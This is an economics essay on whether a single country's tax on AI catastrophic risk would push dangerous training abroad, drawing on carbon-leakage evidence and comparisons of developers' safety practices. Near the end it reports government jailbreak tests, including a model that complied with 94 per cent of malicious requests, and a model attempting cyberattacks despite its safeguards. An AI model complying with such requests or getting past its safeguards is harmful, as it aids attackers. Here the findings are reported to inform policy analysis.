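# Leakage and border adjustment for unilateral taxes on AI risk

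## What an AI risk tax, leakage and a border charge are

An AI risk tax is meant to make developers pay for the expected harm their AI systems impose on others. These harms are improbable but very large, and could occur if, for example, a system escaped its operators' control or helped someone build a biological weapon. If one country levies such a tax and the rest of the world does not, some of the dangerous work may move abroad, which economists call leakage. The remedy they most often discuss is a border charge, a levy on imports that matches the domestic tax. Economists developed these ideas mainly for carbon taxes, whose leakage they have been able to measure, and the ideas are still largely theoretical for AI.

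### Pricing harm with a tax

People who decide whether to do something weigh their own gains and costs, but leave out uncompensated costs to third parties, which economists call externalities. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, brings the external cost into the decision by charging an amount equal to the external cost of one more unit of the activity. The English economist Arthur Pigou published the basic argument in 1920, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, restates it for AI.

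An invented example shows the mechanism. Developers are considering four training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, and expect to gain $100 million, $70 million, $40 million and $10 million from them. Each run carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $500 billion, which is an expected harm of $50 million. Without a tax all four runs go ahead. The developers gain $220 million, everyone else carries $200 million of expected harm, and the net benefit is $20 million. A tax of $50 million per run stops the two least valuable runs. Gains fall to $170 million and expected harm to $100 million, so the net benefit rises to $70 million. (The tax payments move money from developers to the treasury and do not change the total.)

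The government in this example does not need to know what each run is worth, because developers will drop the runs that are worth less to them than the tax. It does need to know the harm, which is hard to estimate for AI. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, since private firms take the gains from frontier development while society and future generations bear the danger, but they call the probability and size of the harm "inherently speculative". The right tax is very sensitive to both. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000, the correct tax would be $5 million, which would stop no runs, but at one in 1,000 it would be $500 million, which would stop them all.

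Firms can respond to a corrective tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something else, or raising their prices, which reduces demand. Faivre and Cen add that switching helps only if it lowers net harm and doesn't just move the harm to where the tax doesn't apply.

### When only one country taxes

Let Home be the country or group of countries that imposes the tax, and Foreign be the rest of the world, which does not. Suppose all four runs would take place in Home, Home's residents would receive all the gains, and a quarter of the damage from any disaster would fall on them. The $50 million tax then costs Home $50 million in lost gains from the two cancelled runs. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, but only $25 million of that is harm to Home. The tax therefore leaves the world $50 million better off but Home $25 million worse off. A government that counted only its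 own residents would set the rate at $12.5 million and stop only one run. A country acting alone therefore has reason to tax too little even if no runs would move to Foreign.

Leakage weakens the case further. Activity leakage is the increase in AI training abroad that Home's tax causes, as a share of the reduction in Home:

activity leakage = extra training in Foreign ÷ reduction in training in Home

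If a run in Foreign replaces one of the two cancelled runs, activity leakage is 50 per cent and the world's expected harm falls by $50 million, half the reduction measured in Home alone. At 100 per cent the tax leaves total training unchanged, and above 100 per cent total training rises. Activity leakage includes both relocation, where the same developer moves its project to Foreign, and runs by Foreign rivals that became worthwhile once their competitors in Home had to pay the tax.

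Training that moves abroad would hardly matter to Home if the harm were local. When a data centre that strains a town's water supply leaves, the strain on the town ends. But an AI catastrophe could spread beyond the country where the training took place, so Home's residents remain exposed to a run that moves. Activity leakage also measures the amount of training, whereas risk leakage measures the danger. Risk leakage is the increase in expected harm from AI developed abroad that Home's tax causes, as a share of the harm avoided by reducing training in Home. The two measures are equal in the example only because every run carries the same risk wherever it happens.

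Relocating a given project is also an all-or-nothing decision. Faivre and Cen warn that small tax changes can produce large adjustments when firms face such choices, so leakage may be close to zero at one tax rate and substantial at a slightly higher one.

### What a border charge does

Suppose an AI service costs $10 to supply from either Home or Foreign, and Home's tax adds $2 to the cost of the Home version. Customers in Home will tend to buy the Foreign service. A $2 border charge on the imported service makes the two prices equal again, so a Foreign developer gains no advantage in Home's market from training where there is no tax.

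Home's developers are still at a price disadvantage abroad, where their $12 service competes with a $10 one. Refunding the $2 tax on exports removes that disadvantage. Together, the import charge and export refund form a full border adjustment, which turns a tax on what Home produces into a tax on what Home uses. Value-added taxes usually work this way, and about 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

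With the export refund, a model that a developer trains in Home and sells only abroad would end up untaxed, although training it was as dangerous as training any other. Without the refund, all training in Home stays taxed, but Home's developers lose foreign customers to rivals who pay no tax. Neither version taxes a model that a Foreign developer trains and sells only in Foreign. The border charge is also hard to set, because an imported AI service does not come with a record of the computing power that went into it.

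### Where a tax could apply

A government can collect a tax on AI risk at several points between the chip factory and the developer's accounts. These points differ in how closely the tax tracks the danger and how easily a firm can avoid it.

The earliest point at which a tax could apply is the chip. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options for American lawmakers, includes a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which importers or exporters would pay. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can count, but the tax would apply before anyone knows whether a chip will train a frontier model or answer customer-service questions.

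A government could also tax the electricity used by data centres, the buildings where the chips run. Utilities already meter this electricity, and the tax would cover both the training of models and their later use, including in facilities that a developer owns. But electricity use is a crude measure of danger. A kilowatt-hour used to store photographs is taxed the same as one used for frontier training, and a more efficient chip lowers the tax bill without making the model any safer.

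A tax on the training run itself would come closer. The usual base is compute, the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators already use compute as a rough guide to danger. Under the EU's AI Act, training compute above a threshold triggers extra safety duties, though no tax (Squire Patton Boggs, *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*). In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that a compute tax would lose revenue because its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A risk tax succeeds if its base shrinks because developers train less, but fails if it shrinks because they reach the same capability with less compute, and tax receipts alone would not show which had happened. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on purchases of computing time would push large firms to build their own data centres, unless it also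 covered internal use.

A tax can also apply at a later stage, when the service is sold. Many proposals here would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers count for billing. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, argue that these existing records would make the tax easier to administer, but that it is a weakness that each company defines its own tokens and the same prompt can produce different counts in different models. A tax on use is more resistant to leakage because customers are harder to move than data centres. However, a token tax misses the training of the model, as Faivre and Cen observe, and a developer that trained a dangerous model but never sold access to it would owe nothing.

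The last possibility is to tax the developer's profit. This is a poor fit at present because, as Ramzanali notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Profits are also easy to move abroad. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, summarised in Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*, found that multinationals shift both profits and investment between countries to reduce their tax.

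Faivre and Cen nonetheless suggest excess-profit or windfall taxes, which apply only above some ordinary level of profit, for the risks of very large models. They concede that such a tax does not price any particular harm at the margin. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with their general rule that when harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, the tax should fall on the activity itself, near the start of the chain. They argue for departing from this rule because thresholds based on model size or compute are brittle and encourage firms to restructure to avoid them. That objection to thresholds is fair, but a tax on every unit of compute would not need one.

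### What governments have proposed and passed

Most of the detailed proposals are American. Leddy describes the federal ones, as they stood in August 2026, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Virginia has gone further and enacted a state tax on the electricity that data centres use. Wingfield (2026) sets out its terms in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. The governor, Abigail Spanberger, said the tax would make the industry pay its "fair share" and protect families from higher costs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

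| Measure | What it taxes | Purpose | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia electricity tax | Data centres' electricity, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to $600 million a year in total | Fair share, household costs | In force July 2026 to June 2028 | Wingfield; Bloomberg Tax |
| Salinas bill, H.R. 10102 | Electricity at data centres above 1 megawatt, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure | Bill, August 2026 | Leddy |
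| Casar bill, H.R. 10044 | Tokens, at a rate that depends on the unemployment rate | Job programmes | Bill, August 2026 | Leddy |
| Wyden draft | Gross receipts of US data-centre operators | Aid to people whom AI harms economically | White paper, August 2026 | Leddy |
| Sanders bill, S. 4825 | Half the stock of the largest AI companies, once | Public ownership and dividends | Bill, June 2026 | Wamhoff and colleagues |
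| Steyer plan, California | Data that large AI companies process, at a fraction of a cent per unit | Sovereign wealth fund | Campaign proposal, 2026 | Bloomberg Government |

These taxes are meant to address jobs and energy costs, raise revenue and give the public a share in the industry's gains, not to reduce catastrophic risk. Even Virginia's enacted tax is far from a corrective one, because collections are capped at $600 million a year. They reach the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and consumption beyond that brings in no further tax.

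Some proposals are more closely related to risk. In the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the law professors whose work underlies the Sanders bill call the bill an important step in mitigating AI's risks, but it would do this by giving the public a voice inside the companies, not by taxing dangerous training. Korinek, in *Future tax policy*, raises the possibility of one day taxing the resources that artificial general intelligence systems accumulate. Faivre and Cen would let tax revenue pay for AI oversight, which could reduce risk even if the tax itself changed no developer's plans. By contrast, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend token taxes specifically for AI's economic risks, which they distinguish from the capability risks that most safety research has focused on.

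No country appears to tax AI risk as such. Published surveys cover the United States far better than other countries, so a small levy or regulatory fee elsewhere could have gone unnoticed, but the international evidence gives little reason to expect one. Bloomberg Government's review in May 2026 found that governments were eager to tax AI but unsure how to define it, and that their main concern was lost jobs. In November the IMF said that tax systems must adapt to AI but proposed no AI tax (Mann 2026, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*).

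### The objection from leakage

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues bluntly that a unilateral US compute tax would not slow AI development worldwide and would only send investment and innovation elsewhere. This implies that activity leakage is close to 100 per cent, though ITIF gives no estimate. Its evidence is that AI firms have begun to look for data-centre sites abroad, most recently favouring Brazil and Mexico, while American policymakers resist construction at home. Those firms are responding to obstacles other than a compute tax, and the examples concern data centres in general, not frontier training.

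ITIF also argues that the tax would raise costs for American users and slow their adoption of AI. This objection is in tension with the one about relocation. If computing could move abroad at little cost, Americans could buy the untaxed service from there and would pay hardly more than before. Their costs would rise much only if moving were expensive, in which case less of the work would leave.

Other critics make narrower claims. Tax Foundation analysts, whom Leddy quotes, warn that proposals to withdraw a depreciation allowance from American data centres may drive investment overseas because the change would not affect foreign sites. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute expects data centres to go abroad if the United States blocks them, but he also predicts that companies will build them at home without the current subsidies. Losing a subsidy raises a company's costs much as a tax does,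 so his position implies that firms would absorb some increase in costs without leaving.

Faivre and Cen also take leakage seriously. They expect mobile firms to shift where they train and run models unless governments coordinate, but they too give no figure. The disagreement is therefore over two quantities no one has yet measured for AI: how much training would leave at a given tax rate, and how dangerous it would be in its new location. These determine whether a country that taxes AI risk on its own reduces the danger or moves it elsewhere.

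## What carbon pricing shows about leakage

Carbon pricing is the closest precedent for a tax on AI risk that only some countries levy. Governments price carbon by taxing each tonne emitted or by setting up an emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and makes firms hold a tradable permit for each tonne. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, report that 38 trading systems were operating in 2025 and covered about 23 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The EU's system, which economists have studied most, began in 2005.

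### The leakage rate and its channels

The carbon leakage rate has the same form as activity leakage, with emissions in place of training:

leakage rate = increase in emissions in Foreign ÷ reduction in emissions in Home

Fowlie and Reguant's *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* expresses the top of this fraction as the product of three factors: Foreign's emissions per unit of output, its output, and the proportion by which that output grows because of Home's policy. Suppose Foreign makes 1,000 tonnes of steel, emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each, and expands production by 3 per cent because of the policy. Its emissions rise by 60 tonnes. If Home's emissions fell by 200 tonnes, the leakage rate is 30 per cent. Regulators seldom know how much extra Foreign will produce or how dirty that production will be, so they use the share of an industry's output that is traded internationally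 and Home's emissions intensity as rough substitutes.

Politicians discuss the competitiveness channel most. A carbon price makes Home's steel more expensive, so customers buy more from Foreign, and over time firms build their new plants there.

Leakage can also happen through fuel prices, even if no factory loses business to a foreign rival. When Home burns less coal, oil and gas, the world price of these fuels falls and Foreign burns more. A border charge does not stop this, because much of the extra fuel goes into things that Foreign never sells to Home. The chip-price channel is the AI counterpart of this effect.

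Technology can reduce leakage. A carbon price encourages firms in Home to develop cleaner methods, which firms in Foreign may adopt. If this effect is large enough, emissions in Foreign also fall and leakage is negative. *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment* (Cameron and Baudry, 2022) notes that policymakers rarely discuss this possibility. *Better understanding the cross-border spillover effects of climate change mitigation* (Dellink, 2026) describes technology effects as underexplored, although case studies suggest that they can be significant.

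Carbon pricing also changes people's incomes, and therefore how much they buy. The models that Chen and colleagues reviewed give different answers about whether this raises or lowers emissions abroad. Their review also describes internal leakage, which happens within Home. If small firms are exempt, business may shift to them from larger firms that pay the carbon price, and the small firms may pollute more. A tax on AI training that applied only above a compute threshold could have a similar effect.

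### What models predict

Most estimates of leakage come from simulations. These usually use a computable general equilibrium model, which is a set of equations for production, trade and consumption across the world economy. Economists add a carbon price in some countries and compare the resulting emissions with those in a simulation without it.

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates of leakage from 25 modelling studies published between 2004 and 2012. Estimated leakage averaged 14 per cent without border charges, typically falling between 5 and 25 per cent, and 6 per cent with them. After adjustment for other differences between the two sets of simulations, a border charge lowered the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points. Charges that covered all sectors, rather than only heavy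 industry, lowered it considerably more. Some leakage remained in most of the economy-wide models, probably because of fuel prices. Leakage above 100 per cent is possible in theory if foreign producers are much dirtier, but no estimate came near it.

Chen and colleagues found a higher average, 27 per cent, in 25 modelling studies of emissions trading, with a range from -8 to 90 per cent. They call the average illustrative and warn against applying it to other schemes. Their average is higher partly because more of their studies cover only the energy sector or a single polluting industry, where leakage tends to be worse. Economy-wide models gave leakage 6 percentage points higher than other models in Branger and Quirion's sample, but 17 points lower in Chen and colleagues' sample.

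The studies agree that leakage falls as more countries join the group pricing carbon, but not on how fast. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, each additional 10 per cent of world emissions that the group covers lowers the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points, while Branger and Quirion's figures imply a fall of just over 1 point. Which countries join also matters. One model in Chen and colleagues' review puts leakage through lost competitiveness at 28 per cent when the EU acts alone and 3 per cent when China joins it. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates a much higher leakage rate, about 70 per cent, for a Danish carbon tax, and attributes this to the EU climate policies that already apply around Denmark.

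### What happened under real carbon prices

The OECD paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) looks for leakage after the fact, using data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. It uses a gravity model, a statistical model of how much countries trade with each other, to estimate how far stricter climate policy in one country raises the emissions from producing its imports. The median leakage rate was about 3 per cent and the average was 14 per cent, because most combinations of country and sector leak very little and a few leak a lot, among them basic metals and small open economies. The average happens to match Branger and Quirion's, but it covers only trade in manufactures and leaves out leakage through fuel prices. A separate OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors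 at risk*, uses a rough calculation to put leakage at about 13 per cent for cement and steel.

Studies of emissions trading have found less leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled the studies with a low risk of bias and found no statistically significant effect on trade in goods or on transfers of emissions within firms, though the evidence on transfers differs between schemes. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed multinationals' emissions by region from 2007 to 2014 and found no significant shift out of the EU. In China's pilot schemes, however, regulated firms did shift emissions to sister companies that the schemes did not cover.

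The clearest effect was on where firms invested. Firms in Italy, Germany and China directed more of their investment to places without a carbon price, and in China they did so within about three years, at an average price of only $5 a tonne. These studies are good evidence that firms respond, but they mostly count subsidiaries or money invested rather than tonnes of carbon, so they don't show how much of the reduction in emissions the response cancelled out.

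### Why forecasts and outcomes differ

The results differ partly because the two kinds of study measure different things. A simulation can add up leakage through every channel across the world economy. A study of past data usually measures one channel, such as steel imports, and would miss a power station in Asia that burns more coal because the price of coal has fallen.

The policies were also milder than the ones in the models. According to Cameron and Baudry, the EU gave away 95 per cent of permits in the first phase of its system (2005 to 2007) and 90 per cent in the second (2008 to 2012). Governments overestimated how many permits their firms would need, and the price dropped when the surplus became known. In the second phase, firms could also use cheap credits from projects in developing countries, and the financial crisis reduced production and therefore demand for permits. Firms had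 little reason to leave, so the absence of leakage in those years is weak evidence about what a high price without free permits would do.

Models of carbon leakage have their own faults, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. Many assume that capital stays in place, which rules out the movement of investment that researchers have since observed. They also depend heavily on trade elasticities, which measure how strongly trade responds to a change in relative costs. Fowlie and Reguant compared two sets of estimates, one based on tariffs and transport costs and the other on energy costs. For ethyl alcohol, the first method gives an elasticity of about 14, while the second gives mostly 3 to 5 for imports. AI training has no comparable trade record from which to estimate an elasticity.

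Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, weighed both kinds of study and concluded that there is "some, but not too much" leakage, about 10 to 30 per cent on average across whole economies. That seems fair, because the observed figures leave out some channels and the higher model figures often come from unusually exposed sectors. At that rate, a country acting alone would keep most of the benefit of its carbon price.

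### Which features carry over to AI

The formula and most of the channels apply to AI with little change, but the percentages do not because they depend on features of carbon and heavy industry that AI only partly shares. The AI column below is based on reasoning about the industry, not on measurements.

| Feature | Carbon | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm cross borders? | Yes | Yes, for a catastrophe |
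| Harm per unit | The same for every tonne of carbon dioxide | Depends on the model and the developer's precautions |
| How harm builds up | Gradually, with total emissions | Possibly all at once, from one system |
| Number of sources | Very many | A handful of leading developers |
| Cost of delivering the product abroad | High for cement, low for electricity | Very low |
| Main input whose price may fall | Fossil fuels | Advanced chips |
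| Spread of methods that use less of the taxed input | Usually lowers emissions abroad | May raise capability abroad |

The analogy is strongest in the first row. Branger and Quirion point out that the location of carbon emissions has no influence on their environmental impact, so moving a steelworks does nothing for the climate. Moving a dangerous training run likewise does nothing to reduce its risk. But while a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, the same amount of compute can carry very different risks depending on who uses it, so AI needs the separate measure of risk leakage.

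It is less clear whether AI risk builds up evenly. If four training runs each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999⁴, or 0.03999 per cent, almost exactly four times the chance from a single run. With risks this small, expected harm adds up much as tonnes do, so it makes sense to say that half of the reduction leaked. Adding works less well if the runs are not independent, for instance because danger begins only when some developer reaches a certain level of capability. What matters most then is whether and when any developer reaches that level. A tax could result in a Foreign developer reaching it a year after a Home developer would have. A count of runs would show 100 per cent leakage, but the world would have gained a year to prepare, which is worth much more than a year's delay in emitting a tonne of carbon.

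The small number of AI developers makes any forecast of leakage less reliable. A carbon leakage rate averages over many decisions, so one firm's choice hardly affects it. Suppose five AI developers of equal size train in Home and a tax leads two of them to stop training there. If both stop training altogether, activity leakage is zero. If one stops and the other moves its training abroad, it is 50 per cent, and if both move it is 100 per cent. Even a good estimate of the average would be little help in predicting which of these will happen.

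AI is probably more prone to leakage than most of the goods in the carbon studies, because its trade costs are lower. Caron bases his conclusion partly on the fact that obstacles to trade are generally large compared with the differences in energy prices that climate policy creates. Those obstacles are smaller for an AI service, which travels over a network, than for a heavy good like cement. Electricity is a better comparison, because it also arrives by wire and the customer can't tell where it came from. One model that Chen and colleagues cite estimates leakage from California's carbon market at 45 per cent, mainly through power from other states, and electricity is also where forecasts and observed outcomes agree best. Low delivery costs make it easy to serve customers from abroad, but the developer still has to find chips, power and a site there.

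The technology channel may work in the opposite direction for AI. A firm that pays a carbon tax looks for ways to use less fuel, and foreign firms that copy its methods usually emit less. A developer that pays a compute tax looks for ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If those methods spread, developers in Foreign can build more capable models with the chips they already have, and Home's tax will have raised the danger abroad. Safety techniques could also spread and would have the opposite effect, but a tax on compute alone gives developers no particular reason to invent them. A tax whose rate fell when a developer took better precautions would give them a reason.

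Bitcoin mining is the closest example of computing that has moved in response to policy. Miners run large numbers of specialised computers to earn new bitcoins, and several governments have banned them. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies several cases where leakage exceeded 100 per cent, so a ban meant to reduce emissions raised total emissions. It argues that leakage depends on whether firms can pass higher costs on to their customers. Miners can't, because bitcoins sell at the same price wherever they are mined. An AI developer whose model is better than its rivals' can charge more for it and absorb some of a tax without leaving. This is a reason to expect less leakage from AI than from bitcoin, although the developer's ability to charge more weakens as untaxed competitors catch up.

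## How risk can leak faster than activity

A tax can reduce the world's total training and still leave the world in more danger, if the training that appears abroad is riskier than the training that stops at home. Risk leakage measures this. If harm rises in proportion to compute, it equals activity leakage multiplied by a harm ratio:

risk leakage = activity leakage × (Foreign's expected harm per unit of compute ÷ Home's)

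This follows from the definitions. The extra harm in Foreign is the increase in training there times Foreign's harm per unit, and the harm avoided in Home is the reduction in training there times Home's harm per unit. The ratio compares the harm per unit of the training that starts in Foreign with that of the training that stops in Home, and either may differ considerably from the average in its country.

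At 100 per cent risk leakage, the extra harm abroad cancels everything that Home gained by training less. The harm ratio at which this happens is the break-even ratio:

break-even ratio = 1 ÷ activity leakage

| Activity leakage | Break-even ratio | Origin of the leakage figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | Median for trade in manufactures under climate policy (Hemmerlé and colleagues) |
| 14% | 7 | Average of carbon models (Branger and Quirion) |
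| 30% | 3.3 | Top of Caron's range for carbon |
| 50% | 2 | Constructed example of four training runs |
| 100% | 1 | Implied by ITIF's objection to a compute tax |

If AI training leaked at the 14 per cent rate typical of carbon models, training in Foreign would have to be about seven times as dangerous per unit as training in Home to fully offset the reduction in risk at Home. If the leakage rate were 50 per cent, it would have to be only twice as dangerous.

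### A tax that cuts training and raises the danger

Suppose Home uses 100 units of compute for training, each with an expected harm of 1. Foreign's existing training doesn't change, so it drops out of the comparison. A tax cuts Home's training to 90 units, but three of the ten lost units move to Foreign, where each has an expected harm of 4. The world now trains with seven fewer units, but total expected harm rises from 100 to 90 + 12 = 102. Activity leakage is 30 per cent (3/10) and risk leakage is 120 per cent (12/10).

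Now suppose the tax also leads Home's developers to take precautions that lower their harm per unit to 0.8. Home's 90 units then carry a harm of 72, and the total is 84. The amount of training that moved abroad and its harm per unit are unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from the 90 units that stayed. Because much more training stays than leaks, a small safety gain in Home can offset the extra harm from leakage. In this example, cutting Home's harm per unit by just over 2 per cent would bring the total back to 100.

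Under a tax on expected harm, a developer that makes its training a fifth less dangerous pays a fifth less tax. A tax on compute does not reward that reduction, and if safety tests use taxed compute, developers might even test less. The two taxes could therefore remove the same ten units from Home and move total harm in opposite directions.

The lower bill also gives a safe developer less reason to leave. Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, derives a similar result for pollution in an industry with a few large firms. In her model, leaked emissions are proportional to the regulated firms' average emissions rate multiplied by the unregulated firms' rate. The regulated firms' rate determines how much a carbon price adds to their costs, and so how much business they lose. The unregulated firms' rate determines how much they pollute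 when they take over that business. Fowlie holds both rates fixed, but *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* allows for improvement, and puts leakage from European steel at 25 to 30 per cent or much higher unless environmental efficiency improves.

A tax on expected harm needs a measure of harm, though, and no direct measure exists. Faivre and Cen consider taxes tied to safety benchmarks more precise than cruder taxes, but warn that developers can game the benchmarks. If Home's developers learned to score 0.8 on the benchmark while their true harm per unit stayed at 1, the tax authority would calculate total harm of 84 when it was really 102.

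### Cases where harm grew as it moved

Nature conservation is a close parallel, because farming a hectare of land destroys far more wildlife in some countries than in others. In *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, Balmford, Ball and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical projects that each return 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature. In Brazil, the lost soy production moves mostly to less biodiverse countries, so the project still does good on balance. In the United Kingdom, the lost wheat, barley and oilseed rape production moves to more biodiverse countries. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the work, the damage abroad is about five times the benefit at home.

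That estimate is exploratory and assumes that other countries replace all the lost production. But with a harm ratio of five, the British project would do net harm if other countries replaced more than a fifth of that production. Real replacement rates can be far higher. When the US government protected old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, annual timber harvests there fell by about 2.1 billion board feet and rose by 1.7 billion elsewhere in North America, so activity leakage was about 80 per cent.

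Researchers have also measured harm after a dangerous industry moved. In 2009 the United States made its limit on lead in the air ten times stricter, while Mexico's stayed the same. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that airborne lead near the affected American plants fell by 44 per cent. Exports of used batteries to Mexico for recycling rose fourfold by the end of 2014. Within two miles of Mexican recycling plants, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by 2 percentage points, from 9.5 per cent, relative to areas slightly farther away. The study measures lead in one country and birthweight in the other, so it doesn't yield a harm ratio. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen also stress that there is little direct evidence of dirty production moving from rich to poor countries, so their study shows that the effect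 can occur but not that it usually does.

### When harm is not proportional to compute

These calculations assume that each unit of compute in a given place adds the same harm. That would be wrong if the first system to reach a new level of capability brought most of the added danger. Anthropic's Mythos, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes as an unprecedented advance in hacking ability, found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A second system of equal ability would add some danger, but probably less than the first.

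Suppose that one run using ten units of compute accounts for 60 of Home's 100 units of harm, because it would be the first to reach such a level, and the other 90 units of compute account for the remaining 40. As before, the tax removes ten units of compute in Home and adds three in Foreign, each causing 4 units of harm. If the tax stops the leading run, Home avoids 60 units of harm and risk leakage is 20 per cent. If it instead removes ten units of compute from the ordinary runs, Home avoids only 4.4 units of harm and risk leakage is 270 per cent. Activity leakage is 30 per cent in both cases.

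Abroad, too, three extra units may let a Foreign developer copy what others have already built, or may let it overtake them and reach the new level. In the second case, all 60 units of harm could return, though perhaps later. A tax based on risk would charge the leading run much more than a later run of the same size, whereas a flat compute tax charges them equally.

Chinese developers have mostly been catching up. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about equal to a model OpenAI had released the previous December. If the main fear is that a new kind of system escapes control, extra compute adds less danger when it goes to a developer behind the frontier than to one at the frontier, so the harm ratio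 could be below one.

The risk of misuse depends on who has access to an ability as well as whether it exists. Leading American developers have restricted access to some of their most capable systems. A follower that reached the same level months later and released its model without restrictions could be the first to make the ability available to criminals. The follower's training run could therefore have a low harm ratio for loss of control but a high one for misuse.

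Proportionality also describes relocation poorly if it treats all training in Foreign as equally dangerous. When a Home developer moves a run to an untaxed country, the staff, methods and safeguards can stay the same, in which case the harm ratio is close to one. In the 100-unit example, suppose that half of the three leaked units are relocated runs with a harm of 1 per unit and the other half belong to riskier rivals. The harm abroad is then 7.5 instead of 12, and total harm falls to 97.5. In this example, the tax reduces total harm whenever relocation makes up more than about 22 per cent of the leaked training. The ratio for a relocated run could still exceed one if Home's inspectors had no access to the new site, or if the model were easier to steal there.

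### How much caution differs between developers

The broadest comparison of developers' caution is the Future of Life Institute's index, in which seven experts grade nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. In July 2026 the scores were:

| Developer | Based in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States* | 2.01 |
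| Meta | United States | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

*Location of the parent company.

The American companies average 1.8 and the Chinese ones 0.7. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is almost twice the gap between those averages. The harm ratio therefore depends more on which developer stops and which one expands than on their countries. It also depends on who levies the tax. If the European Union taxed Mistral and the business went to Anthropic, these scores suggest that the move would make the training safer. In Fowlie's model, too, regulating only some firms can produce lower emissions than regulating the whole industry if the regulated firms are the dirtier ones.

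The scores can't be used as harm ratios, because a company with half the grade is not necessarily twice as dangerous. They also reward disclosure, because the experts relied on public documents and a company survey, which xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer.

Chinese developers disclose less about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a safety framework for one of five Chinese AI agents, compared with about half of the 30 agents it covered worldwide. Both sources acknowledge that companies may do more than they publish. Chinese regulation also requires some safety practices, such as incident reporting,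 that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended.

Tests of the models themselves depend less on disclosure, and some show very large differences. In 2025 NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, tested several models with a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The ratio of about 12 is well above the break-even ratio of seven at 14 per cent leakage.

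Expected harm depends on a model's ability to do damage as well as its compliance rate. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But it achieved the most severe kind of software break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable American models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, achieved it on 20 on average. Multiplying a high chance of compliance by a low chance of success could give a harm ratio above or below one.

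Results also vary with the model and the test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop an exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Such comparisons cover few models because US government testing of Chinese systems has been "slow and sporadic", as a former State Department official put it in Just Security. They also test finished models for misuse, which provides little evidence of how carefully a developer guards against theft or loss of control during training.

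Any ratio would also soon be out of date. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, is an outside safety evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned but had no power to revise or veto. Meanwhile, the leading American companies have weakened earlier promises to pause development, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Both changes would tend to narrow the gap.

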